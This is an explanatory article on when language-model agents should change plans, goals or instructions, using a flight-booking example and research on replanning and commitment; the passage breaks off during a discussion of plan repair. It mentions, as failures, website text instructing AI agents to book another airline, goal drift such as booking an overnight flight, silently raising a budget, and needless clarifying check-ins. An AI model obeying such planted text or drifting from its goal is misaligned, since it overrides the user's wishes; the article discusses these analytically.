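# Adaptability in language-model agents: when an agent should change its plan, goal or instructions, and how to measure it

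## What a language-model agent can change, and what adaptability means

A language-model agent is a computer program built around a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent also searches websites, runs code, edits files or buys things, often for many steps without a person choosing each one. During those steps, circumstances can change or turn out to differ from what the user assumed. An adaptable agent changes course when, and only when, circumstances call for it, and most of the difficulty is in determining when they do.

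Suppose a user asks an agent to book a daytime flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday for no more than €300. The agent may find that the best flight has sold out, that the airline's website is down, or that nothing is wrong. What it should do in each case depends on what it is free to change, which depends on how agents work.

### The agent loop

The paper *DUCTILE* (2026), on engineering analysis, uses an increasingly common definition in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a payment form. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and other instructions and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output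 to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message for the user and no tool call.

In the flight example, the model first requests a fare search. The harness runs the search and adds the list of fares to the prompt. On the next pass, the model picks a 10:40 departure at €240 and requests the booking page, and on the pass after that it pays. If the booking page shows no seats, that result appears in the next prompt, and the model can pick another flight. A refusal reaches the model the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, when the permission settings block a tool, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

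The loop can repeat indefinitely without an effective limit, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes, so developers cap the number of passes or the money an agent may spend. Such a cap will eventually stop an agent that keeps resubmitting a booking for the same sold-out seat, which saves money but doesn't make the agent look for another flight.

The model also keeps no memory from one call to the next, as *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) points out, so the context (all the text the model receives at a given step) must include enough of the history for the next decision to make sense. During a run, an agent can therefore draw only on its context and its weights, the numbers that training fixed beforehand. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation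 may be lost. For example, an agent could stop looking for daytime flights only because the summary left out the word "daytime".

### What an agent can revise, and who controls it

The smallest change an agent can make is to its next action, such as searching again with different dates or opening another page. The model chooses that action within the permissions the deployer or user has set.

Beyond single actions, an agent can change its plan, the steps by which it intends to reach its goal. Codex gives the model a tool named "update_plan", which takes a new plan and an optional explanation, so the model can rewrite its plan as it works. The agent is normally free to do this, since few users care whether it tries the airline's own site before a comparison site. But under a principle that OpenAI added in September 2025, the agent may act only within an explicit or implicit agreement on permitted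 actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this principle to a consultant's scope of work. The agent would need the user's consent for a new plan that involves a €40 subscription to a fare-alert service, even if it led to a cheaper ticket.

An agent's beliefs about its environment are harder to locate. A "belief" here is a proposition that the agent treats as true in its outputs, such as that the listed prices are current or that the saved card still works. Some beliefs come from tool results, some from assumptions that nobody wrote down, and others from the harness. Bolin explains that Codex puts a message in the context describing the working directory. He also explains that if the directory changes during the conversation, the harness adds a new message and leaves the outdated one in place, so the model has to act on the later one. An agent should revise its beliefs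 because of evidence, not because someone tells it to. Beliefs rank above the plan because revising one belief can undo several plans. If the agent learns that an airline doesn't fly on Fridays, every plan that relied on a Friday flight with that airline fails.

The goal is the outcome the user has asked for, together with its constraints. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* separates the goal from the agent's next step. One of its examples is to bring a checkout page's p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay under, below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. Cutting latency from 180 to 135 milliseconds does not complete this goal, and neither does a faster page that fails its tests. The model decides what to try next. It may also start a goal, and mark one complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear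 one. None of this lets the model relax the target to 135 milliseconds. Similarly, "daytime" and "€300" are part of the traveller's goal, so an agent that books an overnight flight has changed the goal, even if the booking succeeds.

Some constraints go unstated. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, imagines a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user had never ruled that out and had no reason to think of it. Agents also have to settle details that a request leaves vague, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges. Reasonable people could differ on whether a 6:15 departure is "daytime", but a 23:50 departure clearly isn't. The line between interpreting a goal and changing it is blurred in places, but many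 cases fall clearly on one side.

Standing instructions are the text that persists from one task to the next, so they have the widest reach. They include the system prompt, which the deployer writes, and saved notes and files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, while Claude, the model, writes a separate set of notes from the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic describes them as context, "not enforced configuration", so they influence the model without binding it. The agent may keep its own notes but may not rewrite the deployer's system prompt. A mistake in standing instructions also affects more tasks than a bad plan does. If the agent wrongly saves a note that a user accepts night flights, the error will affect bookings months later.

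Several people may be entitled to direct the same agent. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, use "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds a product on it, and the user. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks conflicting instructions, from fixed "root" rules through system, developer and user instructions down to guidelines that context can override. A later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank. Tool outputs have no authority by default, but a model may treat a relevant output as implicitly authoritative where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI has since revised the document and says its models do not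 yet fully follow it.

The ranking gives fairly clear answers for the flight. The user can raise the limit to €400 with a second message, but if the deployer has forbidden bookings above €350, that rule still takes precedence. A web page that reads "all travellers should now fly on Sunday" may be good evidence of a strike on Friday, so it may rightly change the agent's beliefs and plan, but it does not authorise the agent to move the trip.

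### OpenAI's definition of adaptability

Shavit and colleagues treat adaptability as one of four components of "agenticness", the degree to which a system can pursue complex goals with little supervision. The other three are goal complexity, environmental complexity, and the ability to work without human intervention. For adaptability, they ask, "How well can the system adapt and react to novel or unexpected circumstances?" They compare an automated customer-service system that follows fixed rules with a human representative, who can handle a request that nobody has made before.

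The definition does not settle which circumstances call for adaptation. A sold-out flight is not novel, and frequent travelers would not find it unexpected, but the agent still has to find another flight. A redesigned booking page is novel, but the agent may only need to find the button. The definition also leaves open whose expectations matter, since a fare rise may surprise the user but be routine for the agent.

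It also doesn't specify what should change. The human representative might respond to an unprecedented request by finding a new way to apply the company's refund policy, or by waiving the policy. Both are reactions to something new, but the representative may not have the authority to waive the policy. An agent is also reacting to something new if it responds to a rise in fares by raising the traveller's budget without telling the traveller.

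Finally, the phrase "adapt and react" doesn't clearly count staying with a plan when no change is needed. "How well" an agent reacts could include not reacting when nothing is wrong, but the wording doesn't require that reading. This looseness matters little in the white paper, which mainly proposes practices for keeping agents safe and accountable and uses the definition only to name one dimension along which systems differ. It becomes a problem when someone wants to use the definition to score agents.

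Adaptability also differs from three related ideas. The first is robustness, which means that performance holds up when conditions get worse, by whatever means. If the booking site drops connections and the harness retries each request automatically, the fault never reaches the model, so the system is robust even though the agent hasn't adapted. An agent can also adapt without keeping its performance up. If every daytime fare rises above €300, an agent that reports this and stops has adapted properly, though its rate of completed bookings has fallen to zero.

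General capability is closer to adaptability, but some evidence suggests that the two differ. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. It used a language model to alter tasks so that the assumptions behind earlier successful runs no longer held, while the objective stayed the same and a solution still existed. Performance dropped substantially across models and sets of tasks, and strong results on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well an agent adapted. These results don't show that capability is irrelevant. An agent with more skills has more alternatives to switch to, but it still has to notice that it should switch.

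Learning, in the sense of training, changes the model's weights, and the change carries over into every later run. Adapting during a run doesn't change the weights, so an agent that picks another flight at 10 o'clock has the same weights it had at 9. Training can still make a model more adaptable. In the same study, further training on altered tasks improved performance on novel ones. Saved notes are an intermediate case, because they have lasting effects without any training.

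### Four outcomes, and the difference between a trigger and a signal

A trigger is a circumstance that gives the agent good reason to change its plan, goal or standing instructions. A trigger has either occurred or not, and the agent either changes course or carries on, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an agent that has settled on the 10:40 flight at €240 and is about to book.

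| | Agent changes course | Agent holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** the 10:40 sells out | Warranted change: it books the 13:15 at €270 | Missed change: it keeps resubmitting the booking for the 10:40 |
| **No trigger:** the 10:40 is still on sale at €240 | Needless change: it drops the booking and starts the search again elsewhere | Rightly holding course: it books the 10:40 |

In experiments, agents have failed to change course when they should and have done so when they shouldn't. A test made up only of cases where the requested flight is sold out would miss the second kind of failure, because an agent that switched flights at every opportunity would do very well on it.

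Needless changes can be small. One fault of an overcautious model, according to Askell and Carlsmith, is that it checks in or asks clarifying questions more than a simple task requires. An agent doesn't need to stop three times to ask whether a €240 daytime flight is acceptable if its instructions already answer the question. A single confirmation just before an irreversible payment is easier to justify. In the cheesecake case, a rule requiring approval for purchases would have prevented the trip to Japan.

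A change is warranted only if it responds to a real trigger, is at the right level, and is made by someone entitled to make it. Suppose the 10:40 sells out and the agent books the 23:50 at €190, although the 13:15 still has seats. The sell-out was a reason to change the plan, but not to drop "daytime" from the goal. Dropping it was a needless change at the level of the goal, and only the user could have authorised it. Moving away from the assigned goal without authorisation from a principal is called goal drift.

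The table assumes that the agent can tell which row it is in. Often it cannot. A trigger is a fact about the world, while a signal is an observation from which the agent could learn that fact. *ComplexMCP* (2026) models an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a decision-maker that never sees the full state of the world and has to act on observations. In simplified form:

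$$O_t \times S_t \rightarrow A_{t+1}$$

Here $O_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (such as a user's message or a tool's output), $S_t$ is the agent's internal state, and $A_{t+1}$ is its next action. The expression has no term for the sell-out, which can affect the action only through an observation.

If an agent searches for fares at 9:00 and the last seat on its chosen flight sells at 9:02, the trigger has occurred but nothing in the agent's context reflects it. Going to the booking page at 9:03 is therefore reasonable. The page's "no seats available" message is the signal, and continuing to try for the same flight becomes a clear fault only after that message arrives. When the user writes to change the budget, the user's message is both the trigger and the signal.

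Signals can also mislead. A server time-out may look like a sell-out, and a banner warning that one seat remains may appear to every visitor, however many seats are left. An agent that abandons the 10:40 because of a time-out has made a needless change, though a more forgivable one than if it had seen no error. The absence of a signal does not always excuse an agent either, because the agent can look for one. Checking the fare again just before payment takes a single tool call. Whether that call is worth making depends on how quickly fares move and how much a wrong booking would cost the traveller.

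## Five definitions of a circumstance that calls for change

Defining a trigger as a good reason to change course does not settle which circumstances qualify, and evaluators have to decide this too. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a language model to judge other agents' runs. Following its prompt, the judge identifies the trigger for each new plan and answers the question "Is the reason for replanning justified?" Two judges with different ideas of what justifies a change could reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

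Work on planning, robotics and language-model agents offers at least five answers, some as explicit definitions and others as rules in working systems. A trigger could be:

1. Surprise: an observation that the agent did not expect.
2. Failure: an action that fails.
3. False assumption: the falsity of an assumption that the plan relies on.
4. Better option: any fact that makes another available course better than the current one, counting the cost of switching.
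5. Changed wishes: a change in what an authorised party wants.

To compare the five definitions, suppose the agent has chosen the 10:40 flight at €240 but has not yet paid, and the 13:15 flight at €270 still has seats. Six things might happen next.

- The airline redesigns its booking page. The button has moved, but the agent finds it at once and the fares are the same. The agent should carry on.
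- The fare-search tool returns yesterday's prices without an error. The 10:40 now costs €320, which is over the limit, so the agent should take the 13:15.
- An 11:30 flight at €180 appears in the results. The traveller has no preference among daytime flights, so the agent should switch.
- The booking page times out once. It would load on a second try, so the agent should try again and keep its plan.
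- The user writes that the Berlin meeting has moved to Monday. The agent should stop booking a Friday flight and settle the new date with the user.
- Text on a travel website tells AI agents to book with another airline. Nobody entitled to direct the agent wrote it, so the agent should carry on.

The table shows whether each event counts as a trigger under each definition. A cross marks a wrong answer.

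| Event | Should the agent change course? | Surprise | Failure | False assumption | Better option | Changed wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page redesign | No | Yes ✗ | No | No | No | No |
| Stale prices | Yes | No ✗ | No ✗ | Yes | Yes | No ✗ |
| Better flight | Yes | Yes | No ✗ | No ✗ | Yes | No ✗ |
| Single timeout | No | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No | No |
| Meeting moved | Yes | Yes | No ✗ | No ✗ | No ✗ | Yes |
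| Website text | No | Yes ✗ | No | No | No | No |

The cases are deliberately awkward, so the number of crosses in a column is not an estimate of how often a definition would fail in ordinary use. Some answers also depend on how one reads the definition.

### Surprise

Research on open-world novelty studies agents that meet conditions their designers did not foresee. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers and strong currents can drag it off course. Langley proposes an agent with a monitoring component that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic component that looks for the cause of a mismatch, and a repair component that corrects the faulty knowledge.

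Goal-driven autonomy also starts from a mismatch, but it can end in a new goal. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced the idea along with an agent called ARTUE. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, sets out how it works. The planner produces a plan together with an expectation of the state that should follow each action. As the agent carries out the plan, it goes through four steps:

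1. Discrepancy detection: it compares what it observes with what it expected.
2. Explanation generation: if the two differ, it hypothesises a cause.
3. Goal formulation: it uses the discrepancy and the explanation to form a new goal.
4. Goal management: it updates its list of pending goals and selects the one to pursue next.

In one of ARTUE's scenarios, a ship sets out to identify nearby vessels. When a submarine unexpectedly attacks, the ship adds the goal of finding and destroying it.

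If surprise were enough for a trigger, the agent would drop its plan over a redesigned page, a single timeout or a line of planted text. It would also miss the stale prices, which look exactly as it expected. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, help to explain why novelty and the need to change come apart. They define novelty relative to a task and to what the agent has already met. In simplified notation, a state of the world $\check{w}$ is novel if

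$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_T(w, \check{w}) > \delta$$

Here $E_t$ is the set of states the agent has experienced up to time $t$, $D_T$ measures how much two states differ for task $T$, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The paper uses a separate measure, regret, to determine whether the novelty matters. Regret is the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best possible action.

They tested this on CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Changing the strength of the push made the agent's predictions of the next state less accurate, but over a reasonable range it kept the pole up just as well. A sideways force that the agent had not accounted for worsened both its predictions and its performance. An agent can ignore a novelty that causes no regret, such as the redesigned page.

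Surprise can be defended as a reason to investigate, with only the result of the investigation being a reason to change. Langley and Aha both use it this way, putting a diagnosis or explanation between the mismatch and the response. This handles the redesign and the timeout, though it requires some extra checking. It doesn't help with the stale prices, because there is no surprise to investigate.

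The extra checking can take a lot of time. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from two known areas before six ships cross a harbour. On its way, the vehicle finds unexpected mines, and only those in the shipping lane endanger the ships. One agent cleared every unexpected mine, another cleared only those in the lane, and a baseline agent ignored them all. When time was short and the number of mines was medium or high, the selective agent got two more ships across than the agent that cleared everything.

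In their other simulation, an employer faced staff disputes. The agent that settled every dispute was slightly ahead at first, but it ran out of money after about 140 of 200 policies and its reputation began to fall. These results favour selectivity when time or money is short. They do not show that an agent can work out for itself which surprises matter, because the researchers set the criteria by hand. In the staff simulation, for instance, a dispute mattered if its intensity reached about 35 on a scale of 1 to 100.

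Kondrakunta and colleagues also give a formal test for when an unexpected fact is a problem. The fact is a problem if the agent has a goal that no plan can achieve while the fact remains true. By this test, a sold-out 10:40 is not a problem, because the 13:15 still achieves the traveller's goal, even though the agent must change its plan. The test suits their purpose of deciding when an agent should take on a new goal, but it is too strict for deciding when an agent should change its plan.

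### Failure

*RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines a novelty as something that leads to an "execution impasse", in which the agent can still produce a plan, but the plan fails in practice because the agent's knowledge is incomplete. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), which concerns agents acting in physical environments, has a broader rule. Its agents revise their plans when execution drifts, a failure occurs, or a safety or coordination signal arrives.

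Failure is popular as a trigger partly because software can detect it easily. An error message needs no model of what the agent expected. Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EGO2WORLD*, use it in a benchmark that turns videos of people cooking into simulated kitchens. The simulator holds the true state of the kitchen, while the agent works from its own partial record, which stores a confidence level for each object and the step at which the agent last observed it. Their baseline agent replans in two circumstances:

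- An action fails. The simulator reports the first unmet condition, such as a coffee machine that is closed when it should be open.
- An object that the plan needs has gone unobserved for more than a set number of steps. The agent then goes back to look at it before continuing.

In both circumstances the agent keeps the steps it has completed and rewrites only the rest of the plan.

The rule about unobserved objects covers more than failure, because it applies before anything has gone wrong. A booking agent could similarly recheck any fare more than ten minutes old, which would catch many ordinary price rises. But this might not catch the stale-price tool, because a second query could return the same wrong price, and the agent would then treat that price as current for another ten minutes.

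An easy way to avoid overreacting to a single timeout is to wait for several failures in a row. Some current systems retry a fixed number of times, according to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026). But the right number depends on what is failing. Three attempts make sense for a slow server, but retrying is pointless when a flight is sold out.

Waiting for failure can also leave the agent with worse alternatives. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2013) compares a driver who discovers a traffic jam only on reaching it with one who hears of it early enough to take another road. Similarly, if the agent learns only when it tries to pay that the 10:40 has sold out, the 13:15 may have sold out too. Retrying does not help with the €180 flight or the moved meeting, because in those cases every action succeeds.

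The number of replans also doesn't show whether an agent responds to the right failures. Cheng and colleagues ran six language models as planners in the same agent. The model that replanned most (1.21 times per task) succeeded on 95% of the tasks it completed, and the one that replanned least (0.28 times) succeeded on 77%. But the model with the highest success rate, 97%, replanned 0.63 times per task. The comparison is rough because the models completed different numbers of tasks, from 117 to 183 out of 299.

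### False assumptions

A definition based on broken assumptions can cover changes that the agent has not noticed. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, counts a situation as novel if it breaks an assumption, stated or unstated, that an agent makes about its environment. *When Successful Strategies Fail* narrows this to assumptions that a successful run depended on. For example, a run that saves its results to a particular folder depends on that folder being writable.

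The narrower version correctly excludes the redesigned page, because the agent may have assumed that the button would be blue but its plan did not depend on the color. The stale prices count as a trigger because the plan depended on the 10:40 costing no more than €300, even though nothing in the agent's context shows that the prices are stale.

Some experimental evidence also supports attending to assumptions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares rules for when an agent working with a partner should interrupt its current activity. The main agent replans when evidence contradicts its beliefs. The alternatives replan every ten steps, whenever the partner finishes something or picks up a relevant item, or whenever a separate language model recommends it. All versions had the same observations. The contradiction rule earned comparable rewards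 with only a few replans per episode in most cases, while the alternatives typically needed from tens to more than a hundred. Some alternatives did better in particular settings, but none did so consistently. The rule is narrower than the definition because a false belief does not trigger replanning until evidence contradicts it.

The timeout is harder to classify. The plan assumes that the booking page will respond, and for a few seconds it does not. Boutilier observes that such failures may be temporary, like a jam on a road that the driver will not reach for several hours. The best fix is to restate the assumption as "the page will respond in time to make the booking", which a single timeout does not make false.

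The €180 flight is a more serious problem for the false-assumption definition, because the plan to book the 10:40 would still work. The definition could cover this case if the plan also assumed that nothing better was on sale. But any fact that favours another course would falsify that assumption, so the definition would become the better-option definition.

After the meeting moves, the 10:40 would still get the traveller to Berlin on Friday, as requested. But the assumption behind the goal, that the traveller needs to be there on Friday, is now false. Extending the definition to such assumptions would cover this case, but it would also encourage agents to abandon goals whenever they doubted the reasons for them. Whether an agent may do that depends on its authority, which a definition about facts cannot determine.

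### Better options

Some systems look for opportunities as well as faults. The agent in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) works out in advance which facts, if they became true, would let it change its plan. After each action, it checks whether any of those facts has become true and, if so, repairs the plan. If the conditions for its next actions are not met, it makes a new plan. A booking agent of this kind would notice the €180 flight.

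Tewari's theoretical model evaluates failures and alternatives on a single scale. The agent compares the value of repairing its plan, making a new one and abandoning the goal. Each comparison accounts for the computation required and a penalty for every action that the revision changes, because other people may already be relying on the old plan. The same new fact can therefore be a trigger at one moment and not at another. For example, if the agent has already paid a non-refundable €240 for the 10:40, the €180 flight is no longer a reason to switch.

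A better option nearly always exists somewhere. Another website may sell the same seat for €1 less, and an agent that chased every such saving would never finish. Counting the time and money that switching takes rules out some of these changes, since saving €1 does not justify starting again on another site. But the definition doesn't specify how long the agent should keep looking, so it is easier to apply after a run than during one.

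The moved meeting reveals a gap, because what counts as "better" depends on the standard used. The 10:40 is still the best choice for the Friday flight the user requested, but it is useless for what the user now wants.

One side of a dispute over goal-driven autonomy supports the better-option definition on this point. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that an agent needs no separate machinery for choosing goals, because designers can turn its various goals into costs and give it the single goal of keeping total cost low. They tested this in a simulation where a Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. Each move cost 1 point, losing the Navy ship cost 40 and losing a cargo ship cost 80. The planner generated 30 possible states of the world, planned five steps ahead in each, and picked the action with the lowest average cost. Over 200 random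 worlds, it did better than fixed patrols and patrols that reacted to attacks, and worse only than a version that could see the submarines. It also began to patrol without being given patrolling as a goal.

The experiment shows that a planner can switch between objectives without a separate goal-choosing component, but not that such a planner outperforms goal-driven autonomy, since McKenney and Ruml did not run a goal-driven agent in the same simulation. They also chose the costs and kept them fixed, which matters more for the moved meeting. If the Navy decided halfway through that the cargo no longer mattered, someone would have to lower the 80. The planner would then act differently, but it could not have worked out the new number from the submarines' positions.

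### Changed wishes

The changed-wishes definition supplies that missing input. Aha mentions an example from planning research called "continual planning", in which human operators can give an agent additional goals while it is running. Similarly, the ranking of developers, deployers and users determines whose later instructions to a language-model agent can replace earlier ones.

Aha writes that goal-driven autonomy, in which agents form their own goals, is useful where the operator is not always available. Underwater vehicles, for example, may be out of contact for weeks. An agent booking a flight can usually message the traveller, so it has less reason to form a new goal on its own.

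This definition correctly excludes the website text, because a travel site is not an authorised party. It includes the moved meeting, even though the user only reported a fact and did not explicitly ask for a Monday flight. The message counts because the definition refers to what the user wants. The agent still has to infer the new wish and should confirm it, since the user may want to arrive on Friday anyway and spend the weekend in Berlin. If the news came from a calendar alert or a colleague's email instead, it would be evidence about the user's wishes and a reason to ask before paying.

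Changed wishes cannot be the only circumstance that calls for change, because the traveller's wishes are the same before and after the €180 flight appears. They also stay the same in the case of the stale prices, where the fare changed but the traveller wanted to spend no more than €300 all along. The natural defence is to restrict this definition to changes of goal and leave changes of plan to the other definitions.

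### A combined definition

The last three definitions fit together if one treats wishes as the standard and facts as what the agent measures against it. A trigger is then any fact, including a change in what an authorised party wants, that makes another permitted course better than the current one by that party's present wishes, after counting the cost of switching. In symbols, the agent has good reason to change when

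$$\max_{c' \in C}\left[V_p(c', s) - K(c, c')\right] > V_p(c, s)$$

where $c$ is the current course, $C$ is the set of other courses that are available and permitted, $s$ is the true state of the world, $V_p$ is the value of a course judged by the principals' current wishes $p$, and $K$ is the cost of switching. The moved meeting changes $p$. The stale prices and the €180 flight are matters of $s$: the true fare lowers the value of the current course, and the new flight adds a better one to $C$. The redesign, the timeout and the website text leave the current course ahead. Since $C$ can include stopping and reporting back, the formula also covers the case where every daytime fare rises above €300.

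A false assumption is now a trigger only if it changes the result of this comparison. Agents still need the false-assumption definition in practice, because they can't list every possible course and work out its value at each step. Boutilier found that calculating when best to check a plan's conditions was very hard for the best exact methods of the time, even for three-step plans, and proposed an approximation that considers each condition separately. An agent can likewise list the few assumptions its plan depends on and check those. It will miss some opportunities, such as the €180 flight, unless it also looks for alternatives.

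The combined definition also covers triggers that are not recent events. Suppose the €180 flight had been on sale from the start and the agent had overlooked it. Nothing in the world has changed, but the agent should switch when it finds the mistake.

The value $V_p$ is still hard to determine. The answer for the €180 flight depended on the traveller's lack of preference among daytime departures. If the traveller had an unspoken reason to land by early afternoon, a cheaper but later flight might be worse. The definition correctly makes the answer depend on that preference, but an evaluator who does not know it cannot tell whether the agent should have switched.

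### What is true and what the agent could have known

The formula defines a trigger, which can occur without a signal to the agent. With the stale prices, the agent has good reason to abandon the 10:40 but can't tell that from the results it has. An evaluator who looked only at the true fare would blame the agent for a sensible decision, and one who looked only at the agent's context would miss that the booking exceeded the traveller's budget.

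Boult and colleagues separate these judgements by calculating two kinds of regret. World regret compares the agent's action with the best action given the true state, so only an observer who knows that state can calculate it. Observation regret compares the agent's action with what the best agent would do given the observed data. Booking the 10:40 has high world regret because the traveller pays €320, but it has no observation regret if no agent could have had more than the stale listing. In their terms, the price change is an "imperceptible" novelty, one that produces no novel observation.

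Conversely, a transmission error can make a familiar, unchanged scene look new, and a timeout caused by the agent's own connection can likewise suggest a change that hasn't happened. The paper advises evaluators to avoid cases where the two kinds of regret differ significantly, or at least to allow for them in the scoring.

The benchmark by Cheng and colleagues stores the true state of the kitchen separately from the agent's record, so it has both things needed to score adaptation. It judges success by the true state, which is the right way to find out whether the coffee got made. To find out whether the agent adapted well, an evaluator would also have to check what the record contained when the agent made each decision.

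The evaluator must also judge whether the agent should have looked further, and Boutilier gives a way to calculate this. The expected value of checking a condition just before the agent relies on it is

$$\text{value of checking} = \Pr(\text{failure}) \times \left(v_{\text{early}} - v_{\text{late}}\right)$$

where $v_{\text{early}}$ is the value of the best plan if the agent learns of the failure from the check, and $v_{\text{late}}$ is the value if it finds out only when the action goes wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the listed fare is out of date by enough to break the budget, and that undoing a wrong booking costs €60. A check would then be worth €3 on average, so an agent that skips one costing a few cents is at fault.

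This simple version assumes that the check gives a correct answer. Boutilier's full model allows for false reports, which matters in the case of the stale prices. Querying the same faulty tool again would be worth almost nothing, whereas the airline's own payment page would probably show €320.

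## When a change of plan is worth its cost

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are useful because people do not constantly reopen them. Someone who has decided to fly to Berlin on Friday can stop considering the train and start looking for a hotel, and a colleague in Berlin can arrange to meet the flight. A traveller who reopened the decision every hour would save no time, and the colleague could not rely on the plan. Changing a plan causes similar losses, which belong in $K$, the cost of switching in the combined definition of a trigger.

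### Bold and cautious agents

Computer agents also have limited time to think. While an agent deliberates, some options disappear and new ones appear, as Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Bratman, Pollack and the computer scientist David Israel had proposed filtering, in which an agent ignores most new options that conflict with goals it has already adopted. An override lets the agent consider a conflicting option if it looks important enough at first sight.

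*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for testing strategies of this kind. An agent moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher chooses. The simulation is deliberately artificial so that researchers can vary one feature at a time.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment was an effective strategy. Pollack then repeated the experiment in a version of Tileworld where the agent also had to refuel and could choose between better and worse ways to fill a hole. She tested each of 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change in the environment,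 with 51 trials of each combination.

The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at rates from 3 to 50 on Pollack's scale, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60. The committed agent's advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. In a slow world, a cautious agent loses little by reconsidering because it has few new options to consider and plenty of time. When the world changes faster, it loses more by spending time thinking. At very high rates, an agent can complete only a small share of its tasks, so a bold agent also loses a lot by ignoring new opportunities.

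In these experiments, the researchers fixed each agent's degree of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide during the run. Their agent treats reconsidering as one more possible action and takes it only when its estimated value exceeds that of the next step in the current plan. In the Tileworld, where they simplified the task to visiting holes, the agent carries on as long as

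$$\ell < \frac{\bar{\ell}}{h}$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to the hole it is heading for, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average distance to a square on the grid, and $h$ is the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last reconsidered. Suppose the hole is 6 squares away and the average distance is 10. The agent carries on if it expects one new hole, because 6 is less than 10, but reconsiders if it expects two, because 6 is more than 5.

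When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale that ran to 80. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. Making each plan take four time steps hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every action. The adaptive agent then scored about the same as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge gave the adaptive agent an advantage by telling it how often holes appeared and disappeared, which a booking agent usually wouldn't know.

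Thinking costs are different for a language-model agent. The model runs on every pass of the loop anyway, so it can reconsider its plan at little extra cost. But some agents write a program that makes many tool calls, and the program then runs without consulting the model. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, tested how much of a running program a reviewing model should be free to change. From the same starting state, they compared three sets of permissions:

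- Keep: the program continues unchanged.
- Edit: the reviewer may also change the inputs to the next tool call.
- Replace: the reviewer may also rewrite the rest of the program.

Keeping the program solved 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. Allowing a reviewer to replace it solved 15 or 16 when the reviewer reasoned at length, but only 10 to 13 when it answered quickly. On simulated household tasks with quick reviewers, permission to replace the program raised successes from 85 to 87 on one set of 87 tasks but lowered them from 134 to 127 on another set of 134. On 585 tasks involving everyday apps, there were 416 successes with permission to replace and 414 without review.

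The reviewer with the widest permissions could always have kept the program, so its losses reflect its choices and how the system carried them out. In two failed runs, it wrote a replacement program that would have worked, then interrupted it with a later revision. A rule that made reviews less frequent by protecting programs from revision for five calls cut the model's logged output by 19.4%, but resulted in one fewer success across 20 runs.

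### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent that decides to change its plan can repair it, keeping whatever still works, or make a new one from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared these strategies and argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one. They measured the distance between an old plan $\pi$ and a new plan $\pi'$ as the number of actions that appear in only one of them:

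$$D(\pi, \pi') = |\pi \setminus \pi'| + |\pi' \setminus \pi|$$

Suppose a trip consists of a flight, a transfer, a hotel and a dinner. Replacing only the flight gives a distance of 2 between the old and new plans, because it removes one action and adds another. A smaller distance means a more stable plan.

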